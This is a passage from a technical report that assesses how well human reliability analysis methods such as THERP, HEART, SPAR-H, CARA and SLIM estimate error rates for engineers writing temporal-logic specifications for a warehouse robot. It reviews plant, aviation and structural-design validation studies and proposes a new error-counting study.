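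The trip system's final failure probability would hardly change, because the human error probabilities affect it only through a ratio. Making the same substitution on both sides of the ratio would lower the failure probability from 0.000187 to about 0.00017.

None of the measured rates strictly fits this task, because they are errors per formula and BAHAMAS uses a single HEP for the whole document. With 25 formulas and an independent HEP of 0.3 for each, the HEP for the task should be almost 1. The method would then give 0.5, only because it halves the writer's HEP when the previous task succeeded. The result of 0.02 shows how sensitive BAHAMAS is to one table value. It is not an estimate for nuclear software, whose requirements engineers usually write in ordinary language and whose developers know the system well.

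### Would professionals do better?

These experiments tested students in short sessions, without tools, on questions chosen to be hard. Each of these conditions could make the results overstate error rates in professional work, but the studies measured the effects of only some of them.

Experience is the factor with the best-measured effect on error rates. Researchers made about 40% fewer writing errors than the logic students in the same study. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on the specification language Z, in which years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. But the UK students had a lower error rate than either group of researchers, so being a student does not reliably indicate a higher error rate.

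None of the studies varied the time available. The students in the second round took a median of 93 minutes over 19 questions, or about five minutes each, which is enough to write one short formula but perhaps not to test it by hand. The UK students' results give some idea of the effect of preparation and time at home. When the 2023 group answered the earlier study's 19 LTL questions as homework, 92% of their answers were correct. That figure includes reading questions and questions about traces. If every error had been in the five writing questions, the writing HEP would have been 0.30, and if the errors had been spread evenly, it would have been 0.08. Writing was the hardest part for every other group, so the true value was probably between the two. Of all the results, this one most supports the view that 0.3 is too high for a well-prepared writer.

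Tools should help, but the size of the effect for LTL is unknown. The students in the second round could check only that a formula was grammatical, not what it meant. Evidence from neighbouring tasks is encouraging:

- In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic did well at building finite-trace LTL queries through a structured interface. Their main errors were confusing "behind" with "in front of" and ignoring constraints.
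- *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes seven master's students who did 42 tasks in Dafny, a language for verified programs, half of them by hand and half with an AI tool. The tool substantially improved their success rate.
- *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) compares people formalising mathematics with and without tools, but with only three or four participants for each problem and condition.

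The most serious objection is that Greenman and colleagues deliberately kept the first-round questions that had exposed the most misconceptions. A real project contains many easy formulas, such as G ¬(in_bay ∧ person_in_bay), and no study has sampled formulas from real projects and counted the errors. Suppose that only one formula in five is as hard as the test questions and that engineers never get the others wrong. The researchers' rate of 0.28 would then fall to 0.056, which is still nine times THERP's 0.006 for omitting or miswriting an item. In a project with 40 formulas, a rate of 0.056 gives a 90% chance of at least one error if the errors are independent.

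Other features of the experiments make the rates too low. Participants received a finished English sentence and a set of ready-made propositions, so they could not forget a requirement or connect "delivered" to the wrong sensor. They also did not have to find out what a client wanted. The panel had only three lights, and Greenman and colleagues suspect that more complicated formulas would reveal further problems.

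Most of the objections don't apply to the *Annals* collection. Its writers were mathematicians who had ten months, could use Lean as they worked, and mostly chose theorems that were easy to state. Expert reviewers had approved every statement, but 22% still contained mistakes.

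## How accurate HRA has proved, and where specification writing falls outside its tests

Most HRA estimates for writing a formula are far below the error rates that researchers have measured. Either HRA is inaccurate in general, or it is unsuited to writing formulas. Tests on plant work help to distinguish these explanations, because researchers could compare the estimates with errors that people actually made. The estimates were usually within a factor of ten for routine actions, but they were often too low when operators had to work out what was going on.

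### Thirty assessors and thirty tasks

Barry Kirwan, a British human-factors specialist, led the most direct test, published in 1997. It covered THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a quick screening method from the British nuclear industry. According to *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008), 30 experienced assessors, ten for each method, had two days to estimate HEPs for 30 tasks. Kirwan knew the error rate for each task but the assessors did not. All but one of the rates came from plant operation or simulator studies.

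On average, 72% of an assessor's estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and no assessor had fewer than 60% in that range. The estimates of 23 of the 30 assessors correlated significantly with the true values. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) reports that no method outperformed the others. It describes the validation as independent, although Kirwan had developed JHEDI.

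A factor of ten is a generous margin. If the true HEPs were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.0001 and 0.1, someone who estimated 0.003 for every task would be within a factor of ten two-thirds of the time. The correlations are better evidence of skill, since they show that most assessors could tell error-prone tasks from safer ones.

The 72% can also be used to estimate roughly how wide the uncertainty range should be. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution centred on the true value, about 39% of them fall within a factor of 3 of it, and the error factor is about 33. Swain and Guttmann suggested error factors of 3 to 5 for routine procedures. An error factor of 33 turns THERP's estimate of 0.012 for the engineer's formula into a range from 0.0004 to 0.4. That range includes 0.28, the rate at which researchers got LTL formulas wrong, but it is so wide that the company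 could expect anything from one wrong formula in 2,500 to two in five.

Kirwan left out knowledge-based actions, and most of the tasks were closer to maintenance than to diagnosing an accident, so the test provides little evidence about an engineer who misunderstands U. Even within this set of tasks, Boring and colleagues report that assessors were inconsistent when they used THERP for cognitive tasks and when they chose a generic task type in HEART. The engineer's HEP was either 0.15 or 0.8 depending on which generic task type was chosen.

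### Examinations, machining and flying

*A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure*, by Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, used far more observations. In 1995 they reviewed reports of the simulator examinations that American reactor operators take to keep their licences. Operators had failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. The researchers estimated HEPs for a random sample of 162 tasks using ASEP, Swain's shortened version of THERP. The average estimate was about twice the observed failure rate. Small estimates were close to the observed rates, but large ones were considerably too high.

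Swain intended ASEP to overestimate, to be cautious. This is a good result for HRA on the kind of work it was designed for. The result covers individual operators carrying out tasks after the diagnosis. The examination reports lacked much of the detail that ASEP needs, so licence examiners filled the gaps from experience.

Boring and colleagues review two smaller tests of HRA outside the nuclear industry. In the first, Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated manufacturing process under 12 combinations of workload, information and incentive. They failed to shut a machine down in time for maintenance at a rate of 0.029. THERP gave 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the modifier, and an expert-judgment method called SLIM gave 0.037. Boring and colleagues question whether every late shutdown was an error, since participants had some incentive to finish the part they were making. In the second, Maguire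 estimated error rates for aircrew with HEART. The estimates were within a factor of ten of rates from US Army records, after an adjustment for unreported errors.

So human error probabilities from plants can transfer to other work, at least when that work is operating equipment. Boring and colleagues found very few tests of such transfer and warned against assuming that the probabilities hold in a new field until someone has checked them there.

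### Crews in a simulated accident

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared HRA predictions with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a full-scale simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The crews worked through easy and complex versions of two accidents: a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of the steam generators' water supply. Thirteen teams of analysts, who had not seen the results, produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 human failure events.

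One of these events was failing to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator. In the easy version, all 14 crews succeeded. In the complex version, where some of the radiation indicators had also failed, seven of the 14 crews did not, which gives an HEP of 0.5 with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.73. No failures in 14 would be unsurprising for any HEP up to about 0.19, so the easy version cannot distinguish an HEP of 0.1 from one of 0.0001. The experiment therefore mainly tests predictions for the difficult events.

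Several analyses underestimated the HEPs for the most difficult events. According to the NRC, some analysts had not considered diagnosis. Others had correctly identified what would make the task hard, but their HEPs did not reflect it.

Analysts often treat diagnosis as finished once the crew has chosen a procedure, but the crews in the loss-of-water scenario had to keep interpreting the plant while they followed one. Two of the three water-level readings were wrong. The crews looked at the level trends, but they were absorbed in a procedure for restoring the supply and did not stop to work out the real levels. An engineer who types a formula while still deciding what the English sentence means is in much the same position.

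Predictions for the same event varied widely between methods, even though the analysts had detailed descriptions of it. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* puts the spread between the calculations and the experiment at "close to three digits", which presumably means three orders of magnitude. No method was consistently the best, and none consistently predicted too high or too low, so an analyst studying the robot can't count on any of them to overestimate the chance of error.

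Some methods ask the analyst to describe how a crew might come to fail, instead of rating a list of PSFs. These descriptions often matched what the crews did, but the HEPs that went with them were not necessarily closer to the observed rates.

The experiment also tested THERP's equations for dependence. Every crew that missed the first deadline for starting an emergency cooling method still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most analysts had assumed that the first failure made the second much more likely, so their HEPs were too high. The crews recovered as conditions in the plant changed and new information reached them. A reviewer who rereads one of the robot's formulas with the same misconception gets no new information, so this result doesn't justify giving the reviewer more credit.

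### Two analysts with the same method

Some of the variation comes from the analysts. In the European comparison of the 1980s, the teams did not all analyse the same event until the third round, when the organisers gave them one precisely defined failure to quantify. Boring and colleagues report that the teams' estimates still differed considerably. Teams using THERP sometimes consulted different tables, and often picked different rows from the same table. The organisers had no observed error rates, so they could not say which team was right.

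Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report a more recent test with nine teams. Four methods had two teams each, and the ninth team used a hybrid. Unlike the teams in the Halden study, they could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview staff. Four crews then worked through the scenarios in the plant's own training simulator. Liao and colleagues had data for four events:

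| Difficulty of the event | Crews that failed | How the predictions did |
|---|---|---|
| Very difficult | 4 of 4 | Many teams' HEPs were too low |
| Difficult | 3 of 4 | Some teams ranked it above the hardest event |
| Fairly difficult to difficult | 0 of 4 | Most methods ranked it correctly |
| Easy | 0 of 3 | All teams ranked it easiest, but their HEPs varied greatly |

For most events, two teams using the same method produced estimates within about an order of magnitude of each other, which is better agreement than the Halden results had suggested. Liao and colleagues think the plant visits may have helped, and that analysts had learned from the earlier study. The analysts were also predicting the behavior of American crews, whose habits they knew.

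Liao and colleagues take the disagreement over the easiest event as a sign that analysts do not agree on what the human error probability should be when conditions are good. This matters for formulas because an estimate of how often a careful engineer drops a symbol depends on that baseline.

The remaining differences came largely from decisions that the methods leave to analysts, such as when to credit recovery, how to divide up a task and how much to trust a trainer's opinion. When a method had no PSF for something that obviously mattered, some analysts stretched another PSF to cover it. An analyst assessing the robot's formulas has to stretch PSFs at nearly every step, so two analysts would probably differ by at least as much as they did in the simulator study. An order-of-magnitude difference in HEP, from 0.003 to 0.03, raises the chance of at least one error in 40 formulas from 11% to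 70%, assuming errors are independent.

### What critics say and how practitioners reply

Regulators knew about these inconsistencies before the simulator studies. NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) responded to two frequent complaints, that practitioners treat human performance inconsistently and that methods make different assumptions. Its reviewers compared ten methods and tools with a list of good practices and advised analysts to match the method to the question. For example, a method that predicts failure only from the time available is unsuitable for finding out why people fail.

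That advice counts against using THERP's diagnosis table for requirements. But the review assessed whether a method guides an analyst through the right steps, and an analyst can follow every good practice and still get the wrong HEP. The NRC also wrote the review for nuclear plants running at full power.

A deeper criticism is that HRA lacks an adequate theory of how people think. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, argue that early methods treated a person like any other component that can fail, and that later methods only partly corrected this. They doubt that better practice alone will solve the problem. In one of their examples, team members are supposed to check each other's work, but each wrongly assumes that someone else has done the checking.

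Julius answered such criticisms at the 2022 panel on whether THERP is still relevant. He accepted that THERP lacks a cognitive model and that deciding how finely to divide a task is a problem when using it. But he argued that the part covering carrying out actions works well for many plant scenarios, that the task analysis is sound, and that an industry users' group has kept adapting the method. He added that risk assessments using HRA have reduced risk at American plants.

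The examination results support Julius on carrying out actions. The reduction in risk is weaker evidence that the numbers are accurate, because an analyst who notices a badly labelled valve can have it relabelled whether or not the estimated human error probability was right. Julius also regarded advanced reactors, with their new interfaces and automation, as the bigger question for THERP. Writing a robot's objective is much further removed from the control-room work on which THERP has a track record.

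Later "second generation" methods were meant to add the psychology that earlier ones lacked, but in 2009 Bell and Holroyd wrote that nobody had yet validated them empirically. The Halden study then tested several, including CREAM, and none consistently beat the older methods. The NRC first released IDHEAS-ECA in 2020, too late for either simulator study to test it.

The third common complaint is that methods reuse one another's numbers. SPAR-H drew on THERP, HEART, CREAM and ASEP, and Bell and Holroyd say this may make it look more validated than it is. They also note that two assessors using HEART, which analysts have applied in medicine, rail and aviation, can get very different HEPs for the same task. Wide use shows that people find a method practical, but not that it is accurate.

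### Comparing the tests with the engineer's work

A method's validated range is the set of tasks, people and conditions for which researchers have compared its predictions with observed errors. Writing the robot's formulas differs from the tasks in the plant tests in at least six ways.

| | Plant tests | Writing the robot's formulas | Probable effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly trained plant staff | Anyone from a student to a specialist | Too low, especially for newcomers |
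| Guidance | Written procedures | A blank page and the company's wishes | Too low |
| Time | Often minutes | Often days or weeks | Could be too low or too high |
| Success | A criterion fixed in advance | What the company wanted, which it may dispute | Undefined until the company decides |
| Errors | Many separate slips | Misconceptions that colleagues may share | Too low after review |
| Feedback | The plant often responds quickly | Perhaps none until the robot is in use | Too low |

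Reactor operators have to pass examinations before they can work in a control room, and again to keep working there. Engineers don't have to pass any such test before writing LTL formulas. In the LTL experiments, the error rate for writing ranged from 0.23 to 0.66, depending on the group. An HEP estimated for qualified people will be too low for most newcomers and may be too low for specialists as well, though the questions in those experiments were deliberately hard.

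A procedure limits the errors a plant operator can make because it specifies most of the decisions in advance. Someone writing a formula has to choose every logical operator and can choose badly in many ways. The Halden crews had procedures but still failed often when their instruments misled them, and the analysts underestimated how often. Estimates for work without a procedure are likely to fall even further below the true error rate.

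A method that lowers the human error probability (HEP) for extra time, as SPAR-H does, will underestimate the chance of error for an engineer with a lasting misconception. A method that ignores extra time may overestimate it for an engineer who spends a week trying the formula on examples. Whether the estimate is too low or too high depends on how the engineer uses the time, which none of these methods records.

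In both simulator studies, the researchers defined failure before the crews started, usually as not completing an action by a certain point, so that they could observe it. Specification writing can lack such a definition. If the company has not decided whether one delivery can cover three orders, a formula that allows this is neither right nor wrong. The HEP is then undefined, and widening the uncertainty range does not change that.

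Shared misconceptions do not change the human error probability (HEP) for a single formula, but they do affect the result when analysts combine HEPs. If the calculation assumes that errors are independent, the estimated probability of error after review will be too low, while the estimated chance that a project contains any errors may be too high.

A task can fall within the range HRA has been tested on even if its errors have delayed effects. Kirwan's tasks were largely maintenance tasks, and a maintenance worker who leaves a valve shut causes no immediate trouble. But someone can inspect the valve, whereas a deadline omitted from a specification leaves nothing to inspect. Estimates for specification writing will therefore be too low if they assume the usual chances of noticing an error.

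Four of these differences lower the estimate, which fits the measurements. However, an analyst can't fix this by raising every HEP, because some methods already have multipliers for inexperience and poor feedback. With those multipliers, HEART and SPAR-H gave the engineer HEPs of 0.8 and 0.67, well above the researchers' 0.28. An unadjusted table value is probably too low, but by an unknown amount.

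Of the engineer's six steps, only the last, retyping the finished formula, falls mostly within the range where HRA has been validated. Retyping is routine and has a definite right answer, but misunderstanding a keyword is an error outside that range. Some errors in other steps are also within it, such as forgetting a wish that a manager stated in step 1 or skipping the check in step 5. Omitting or miswriting an item in steps 2 and 4 is near the edge. The LTL experiments give some support for using HRA there, since the rate of missing brackets was compatible with THERP's value.

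The tests of HRA don't cover any part of specification writing that depends on meaning. This includes working out what the company has left unsaid, connecting "delivered" to the right event in step 3, choosing between U and W in step 4, and noticing in step 5 that a formula permits too much. The robot's more serious errors arise in these same tasks.

### The case for using HRA anyway

A company that trains a robot without estimating p is acting as if errors in the formulas were too rare to matter. To produce an HRA estimate, an analyst at least has to list the steps, name the possible errors and write down each assumption, so that somebody else can object. Even if the estimated probabilities are wrong, their ranking may still be right, which is all the company needs to decide what to check first.

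The first half of this argument is fairly sound for the decision whether to check at all. Even THERP's low estimate implied a 38% chance of at least one wrong formula in 40, so an analyst who relied on it would still have told the company to check, even though the estimate was far off.

HRA is less useful for deciding when to stop checking. The assumptions behind the calculation for the nuclear trip system were clearly stated, but substituting an error rate of 0.3 in a single task changed the result from one faulty set of requirements in 6,200 to one in 50. A robotics company that got a similarly low figure might reasonably have cancelled a further review that it needed, while a company with no estimate might have been more careful. Adhikari and colleagues warn that people who trust these models too much also trust the resulting probabilities too much.

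Still, that substitution was possible only because the researchers had published every HEP and level of dependence, whereas a hunch has no such figures to correct. This advantage is smaller for the judgments behind the numbers. The NRC found SPAR-H's arithmetic easy to follow, but found that the reasons for an analyst's ratings were clear only if the analyst had documented them well.

The plant tests give mixed support to the argument about rankings. Most of Kirwan's assessors produced estimates that rose with the true HEPs, and most methods in the US study ordered the events nearly correctly, but many analyses in the Halden study did not. In Zimolong's experiment, the overall estimates from THERP and SLIM were close to the observed rate, but the experts' ranking of the 12 conditions had a correlation of only 0.38 with the real order. The judges were not HRA specialists, which may explain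 the poor ranking, but the result still shows that a ranking can be inaccurate even when the absolute estimate is close.

The LTL experiments provide a small test of HRA on specification writing itself. Errors involving the meaning or placement of operators were much more common than purely typographical ones. HEART and SPAR-H match this order, since they give complex tasks and diagnosis higher nominal HEPs than routine tasks and actions. The THERP rows chosen for software requirements give the opposite order, so a company that used them to plan its checks would look for typing errors first.

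All three methods also predict that newcomers err more often. THERP doubles the error probability for a dynamic task, HEART multiplies it by up to 3, and SPAR-H multiplies it by 10 for diagnosis. The American logic students erred about 1.7 times as often as the researchers, but the British students did not. An analyst therefore cannot safely rank authors by experience without also knowing how they prepared and worked.

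Adhikari and colleagues think HRA is probably most useful when designers use it to recognise possible errors and rank them roughly. The Halden results fit this view, since analysts were often better at describing how a crew would fail than at estimating how often. For the robot, an analyst could predict that someone will read "until" in its everyday sense, and the company could then test that formula on a day without clearance. Neither the plant tests nor the LTL experiments examined whether an analyst could also pick out the riskiest of 40 formulas, and do it better than the engineer who wrote them.

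## Producing error probabilities for specification writing itself

HRA has no tested error probabilities for the parts of specification writing that depend on meaning, so anyone who wants them must collect new data. Analysts have had the same problem in other professions. In air traffic control, they kept HEART's arithmetic and replaced its contents. In structural engineering, researchers measured how often people made errors in small design tasks and used the results to model a whole design.

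### HEART for controllers, train drivers and hospitals

Gibson and Kirwan, in *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, describe a version of HEART for air traffic controllers called Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA). It has HEART's formula but a new set of 13 task types. To find an HEP for a task type, the developers gathered error rates from a database, research papers and simulations, and took their geometric mean. Where they had too few rates to average, they chose a single one and recorded the reason. These are some of the results:

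| Task type | HEP | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal slip in an instruction | 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.003 |
| Searching a display with confusable information | 0.005 | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| Solving a complex conflict between aircraft under time pressure | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Noticing an unanticipated change on the radar display | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Solving a conflict of some complexity | 0.01 | Holding value |
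| Planning aircraft in and out of a sector | 0.01 | Holding value |
| Offline tasks | 0.03 | None |

Four task types have a holding value, which is a placeholder until better data arrive. All four involve recognising conflicts, resolving them or managing traffic, so the developers were short of data on judgment and planning even in a profession with plenty of simulators. Offline tasks, which are probably the closest to writing a specification, have the same HEP that HEART gives to tasks that fit none of its other descriptions.

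The developers took CARA's multipliers for working conditions from HEART, SPAR-H, CREAM and similar methods, so CARA is only partly independent of them. Gibson and Kirwan tried CARA on three existing safety cases. In one of them, an earlier analyst using HEART had fitted every task into two task types, while CARA offered six that suited the work better. This is an advantage because the choice between two HEART task types changed the robot engineer's HEP from 0.15 to 0.8. The HEPs from CARA were mostly within a factor of ten of HEART's, but as Gibson and Kirwan acknowledge, that comparison doesn't show whether either method is right.

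Railways also have their own method, Railway Action Reliability Assessment (RARA), which Gibson, Mills and colleagues (2013) present in *Railway action reliability assessment, a railway-specific approach to human error quantification*. In *Improving Human Reliability Analysis for Railway Systems Using Fuzzy Logic*, Ciani calls it the only published method developed specifically for rail.

More recent railway work has produced HEPs from ordinary operations. Railways record when a train passes a red signal, but calculating an HEP also requires the number of times drivers approached one. *At the limit?* (Harrison, Stow and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that estimates this number every day from live data on thousands of British signals. Freight drivers had higher error rates than passenger drivers. A robotics company could count its opportunities for error just as easily, because its version-control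 system keeps every submitted formula, but counting the errors would be harder.

In *Development and Application of a Human Reliability Analysis Method for Radiotherapy Applications*, Pandya developed the first HRA method for radiotherapy, with its own task types and influencing factors. No suitable error data existed, so the reference values came from expert judgment. A method for specification writing could start the same way, but new task names alone would not make its error probabilities more accurate.

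### Measuring errors in structural design

Structural design is a closer precedent because the designer works at a desk, without alarms or a control panel, and an error can go unnoticed until the structure bears a heavy load. Two engineers in Australia, R. E. Melchers and M. G. Stewart, conducted the main studies.

Melchers began by giving small tasks to 423 engineering students, according to Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*. Stewart (1992), in *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, combined the results with an error rate for chart reading from surveys of professional engineers:

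| Small task | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Looking up a value in a table | 0.0126 |
| One-step calculation | 0.0128 |
| Picking the right value from a ranked table | 0.0135 |
| Reading a value from a chart | 0.0200 |

The error rate rises in proportion to the number of steps in the calculation, so it is 0.064 for five steps. The rate for one step is close to THERP's 0.01 for simple arithmetic, which is some evidence for THERP's accuracy.

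Stewart then modelled the design of a concrete beam as 11 steps, most of them made up of these small tasks. A computer simulated the design process many times. At each step, a random number determined whether the designer made an error, and if so, another determined its size. The simulated designer also went back over earlier steps whenever a result looked unreasonable. The program then calculated the probability that each finished beam would fail under load.

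For a ten-metre beam, the simulated designers made an average of 0.29 errors per design, and 0.08 remained after they had corrected themselves. They corrected 88% of the errors in reading the chart but only 30% of those in looking up tables. A misplaced decimal point can make a result a thousand times too large, whereas the neighbouring entry in a table looks perfectly plausible. (So does an LTL formula without its G.)

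About 7% of the finished designs contained an error, and these accounted for roughly four-fifths of the average failure probability. The average across all designs was 0.0045, compared with 0.0009 for designs without errors. Stewart emphasises designs with several errors, which were individually the most likely to fail, but designs with a single error contributed more to the total because they were much more common.

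The model's treatment of self-correction would be hard to apply to formulas. The simulated designer accepts a beam only if its depth is within 50% of the correct depth, which is available to the program. An experienced engineer may be able to judge beams that way, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how far a formula is from the right one, so an analyst can't assume that writers would catch a similar share of their errors. Stewart also left out omissions, assumed that errors at different steps were independent, and focused on slips rather than conscious mistakes such as choosing the wrong combination of loads.

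Melchers and Stewart tested whether error rates for small tasks could predict errors in a larger one. *Human Error in Structural Design Tasks* (Melchers, 1989) reports "reasonable agreement" between a simulation and a survey in which people did the whole task, which Ren and colleagues describe as part of designing a one-storey steel frame. *Simulation of human error in a design loading task* (Stewart and Melchers, 1988) made a similar comparison for load calculations and also found the model realistic. However, Melchers and Stewart were testing their own model, and they compared the results of calculations rather than how often buildings failed. None of the BAHAMAS calculations has been tested this way.

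Stewart later surveyed 25 design tasks of similar difficulty and found an average error rate of 0.0163. Of three statistical models, a beta-binomial distribution, which allows some people to be more error-prone than others, fitted best. The LTL experiments suggest that a model of errors in formulas should also allow for such differences.

Designers of later methods have used these measurements as a reference. De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, adapted CREAM's probabilities to seven design tasks, then halved them all after comparing them with Stewart's. Their HEP for a calculation is 0.000026 if it is skill-based and 0.02 if it is knowledge-based, so an analyst's choice of label can change the HEP almost 800-fold. De Haan and colleagues call the HEPs "quite subjective" and say the model can compare design processes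 but not give absolute failure probabilities.

### How many formulas a trial needs

The most direct way to get an HEP for formulas is to do what Melchers did, and have people write them while somebody counts the errors. The number of formulas needed depends mostly on how small the HEP is. If the true HEP is p and errors are independent, the probability of writing n formulas without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a trial with no errors, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

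(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support THERP's default of 0.003, engineers would have to write about 1,000 formulas without an error. Supporting the 0.0001 that BAHAMAS assigns to defining a system's purpose would take about 30,000 opportunities without an error. At five minutes each, roughly the students' pace in the LTL experiments, the work would take 83 hours for the larger HEP and 2,500 for the smaller. A single error raises the upper bound to about 4.7 / n, so supporting 0.003 would then take nearly 1,600 formulas.

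High error rates take much less data to measure. If the HEP is around 0.3, as it was for researchers on difficult formulas, 323 independent formulas are enough to estimate it to within 0.05.

The weak point in all of these numbers is the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose again that all the errors come from the 5% of engineers who misunderstand an operator and get every formula wrong, for an HEP of 0.05. If a company has 25 engineers write 40 formulas each, the probability that none of them has the misconception is 0.95²⁵, or 28%. The company would then see 1,000 correct formulas and conclude that the HEP is below 0.003, when it is really about 17 times higher. Having the same people write more formulas would not help. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of engineers have the misconception, the company needs to test about 60 people and find that none of them has it.

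Real cases are less extreme, and statisticians usually allow for them by multiplying the required sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of formulas per person and ρ is the correlation between errors in two formulas by the same person. With ten formulas each and a ρ of 0.2 (a guess), the multiplier is 2.8. The 323 formulas then become about 900, from 90 people.

### SLIM: estimating between two measured tasks

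No trial could cover every combination of formula, writer and working conditions. The Success Likelihood Index Method (SLIM) estimates HEPs for the combinations in between. Judges give each relevant condition a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and rate it from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The weighted sum of the ratings is the success likelihood index, or SLI. For the engineer who writes the nested formula with a clearance rule, the judges might choose these values:

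| Condition | Weight | Rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity of the formula | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Experience with LTL | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Clarity of the English sentence | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Feedback about what the formula means | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| SLI | | | 0.50 |

SLIM assumes that the logarithm of the HEP falls along a straight line as conditions improve:

log₁₀(HEP) = a × SLI + b.

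Two tasks with known HEPs, called anchors, fix a and b. Say that a hard formula has an HEP of 0.3 and an SLI of 0.2, and an easy one has an HEP of 0.03 and an SLI of 0.8. Then

a = (log₁₀ 0.03 − log₁₀ 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.2) = −1.67

and b is −0.19. At an SLI of 0.5, the HEP is about 0.095. This is the geometric mean of the two anchors, because 0.5 is halfway between them.

INTENT's developers gave up SLIM partly because they lacked anchors. For LTL, the experiments with researchers now provide a reasonable hard anchor. The easy anchor of 0.03 is made up, because nobody has measured the error rate for simple formulas in working conditions. If it were 0.003, the engineer's HEP would fall from 0.095 to 0.03. The steeper line would also give an impossible HEP of 1.4 at an SLI of 0, so an analyst should be wary of using SLIM outside the range of its anchors.

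A line fits any two points exactly, so a third measured task is needed to test whether the relationship is linear. The anchors should also involve the same kind of error as the task being estimated. More sleep might reduce missing brackets without helping an engineer who misunderstands U, so slips and misconceptions need separate lines.

Judges can also rank the working conditions badly, as they did in the simulated machining experiment. A good pair of anchors can keep the HEPs in a sensible range even when the judges are poor at telling formulas apart.

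### Scoring the experts

Some experts are better than others at estimating HEPs and at judging how uncertain their estimates are. The Classical Model, developed by Roger Cooke at Delft, tests experts on questions whose answers the organisers already know. Ren (2024), in *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, used it with 14 experts from the Dutch construction industry. Each expert answered ten of these calibration questions and nine questions about how a working condition would affect an HEP. The experts could not tell the two kinds apart. For every question, they gave a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile.

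The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The score for statistical accuracy is the probability that such an expert would deviate from this pattern at least as much as the actual one did. With N questions, observed shares sᵢ and expected shares pᵢ, the organisers calculate

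2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two imaginary experts who answer ten questions:

| Expert | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

B gave ranges that were supposed to contain 90% of the answers, but six out of ten answers fell outside them. An expert could avoid this by giving enormous ranges, so the method also uses an information score, which is higher for narrow ranges. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight. Ren notes that accuracy scores vary far more between experts than information scores do, so A would get nearly all the weight. With the common cut-off of 0.05, B would get none.

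This is better than averaging everybody's guesses, but ten questions are not many, and they have to resemble the real ones. Someone who can predict how often engineers misread a reinforcement table may know nothing about temporal logic. For specification writing, the organisers could ask experts to predict the results of LTL experiments they have not read about, or withhold some results of a new trial for the experts to predict.

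Ren's 14 generic task types include "documenting the design and preparing specifications", by which Ren means written instructions for builders. In an earlier survey, experts linked this task to ten important working conditions, and Ren concludes that it is more vulnerable to error than most of the other types. That doesn't follow, because a task can be sensitive to many conditions and still have a low human error probability.

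Once the experts have given a distribution for the HEP, Bayesian updating can combine it with error counts. Suppose their pooled opinion is worth about as much as having seen 2 errors in 20 formulas, which a statistician would write as a Beta(2, 18) distribution. A trial then finds 12 errors in 60 formulas, each by a different person. The updated distribution is Beta(14, 66), and its mean is

(2 + 12) / (20 + 60) = 0.175,

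with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.27. The result depends on how much weight the prior opinion gets. If an analyst had treated THERP's 0.006 as equivalent to 6 errors in 1,000 formulas, the same trial would have given only 18 / 1,060, or 0.017. Nobody has watched engineers write those 1,000 formulas, so a prior taken from THERP should count for far less.

### A study for the warehouse robot

To produce usable HEPs for the robot's formulas, a study might recruit 80 engineers who write objectives for robots or soon will. The researchers would record which course each of them took, because people from the same course may share misconceptions. Each engineer would write formulas for ten requirements over a normal working week.

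The requirements should be a random sample from real projects, unlike the deliberately hard questions in the LTL experiments. Such a sample would include many formulas as simple as G ¬(in_bay ∧ person_in_bay) and would supply the easy anchor that SLIM lacks.

Half of the engineers would receive a finished English sentence for each requirement. The other half would talk to someone from the company and write the sentence themselves. Any difference in error rates would estimate how much goes wrong before anyone writes a formula, which the existing experiments could not measure.

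The researchers would count errors per requirement, using traces the company had labelled beforehand, as in the definition of the human failure event. For each error, they would note the step where it arose and whether it was a slip, a misunderstood operator or a missing condition.

The engineers should have the tools they normally use. In late 2026 these often include a language model, so half of each group could start from a model's draft and the rest could write from scratch. The researchers would have to report which model they used, since the results for the first half will go out of date when a better model replaces it.

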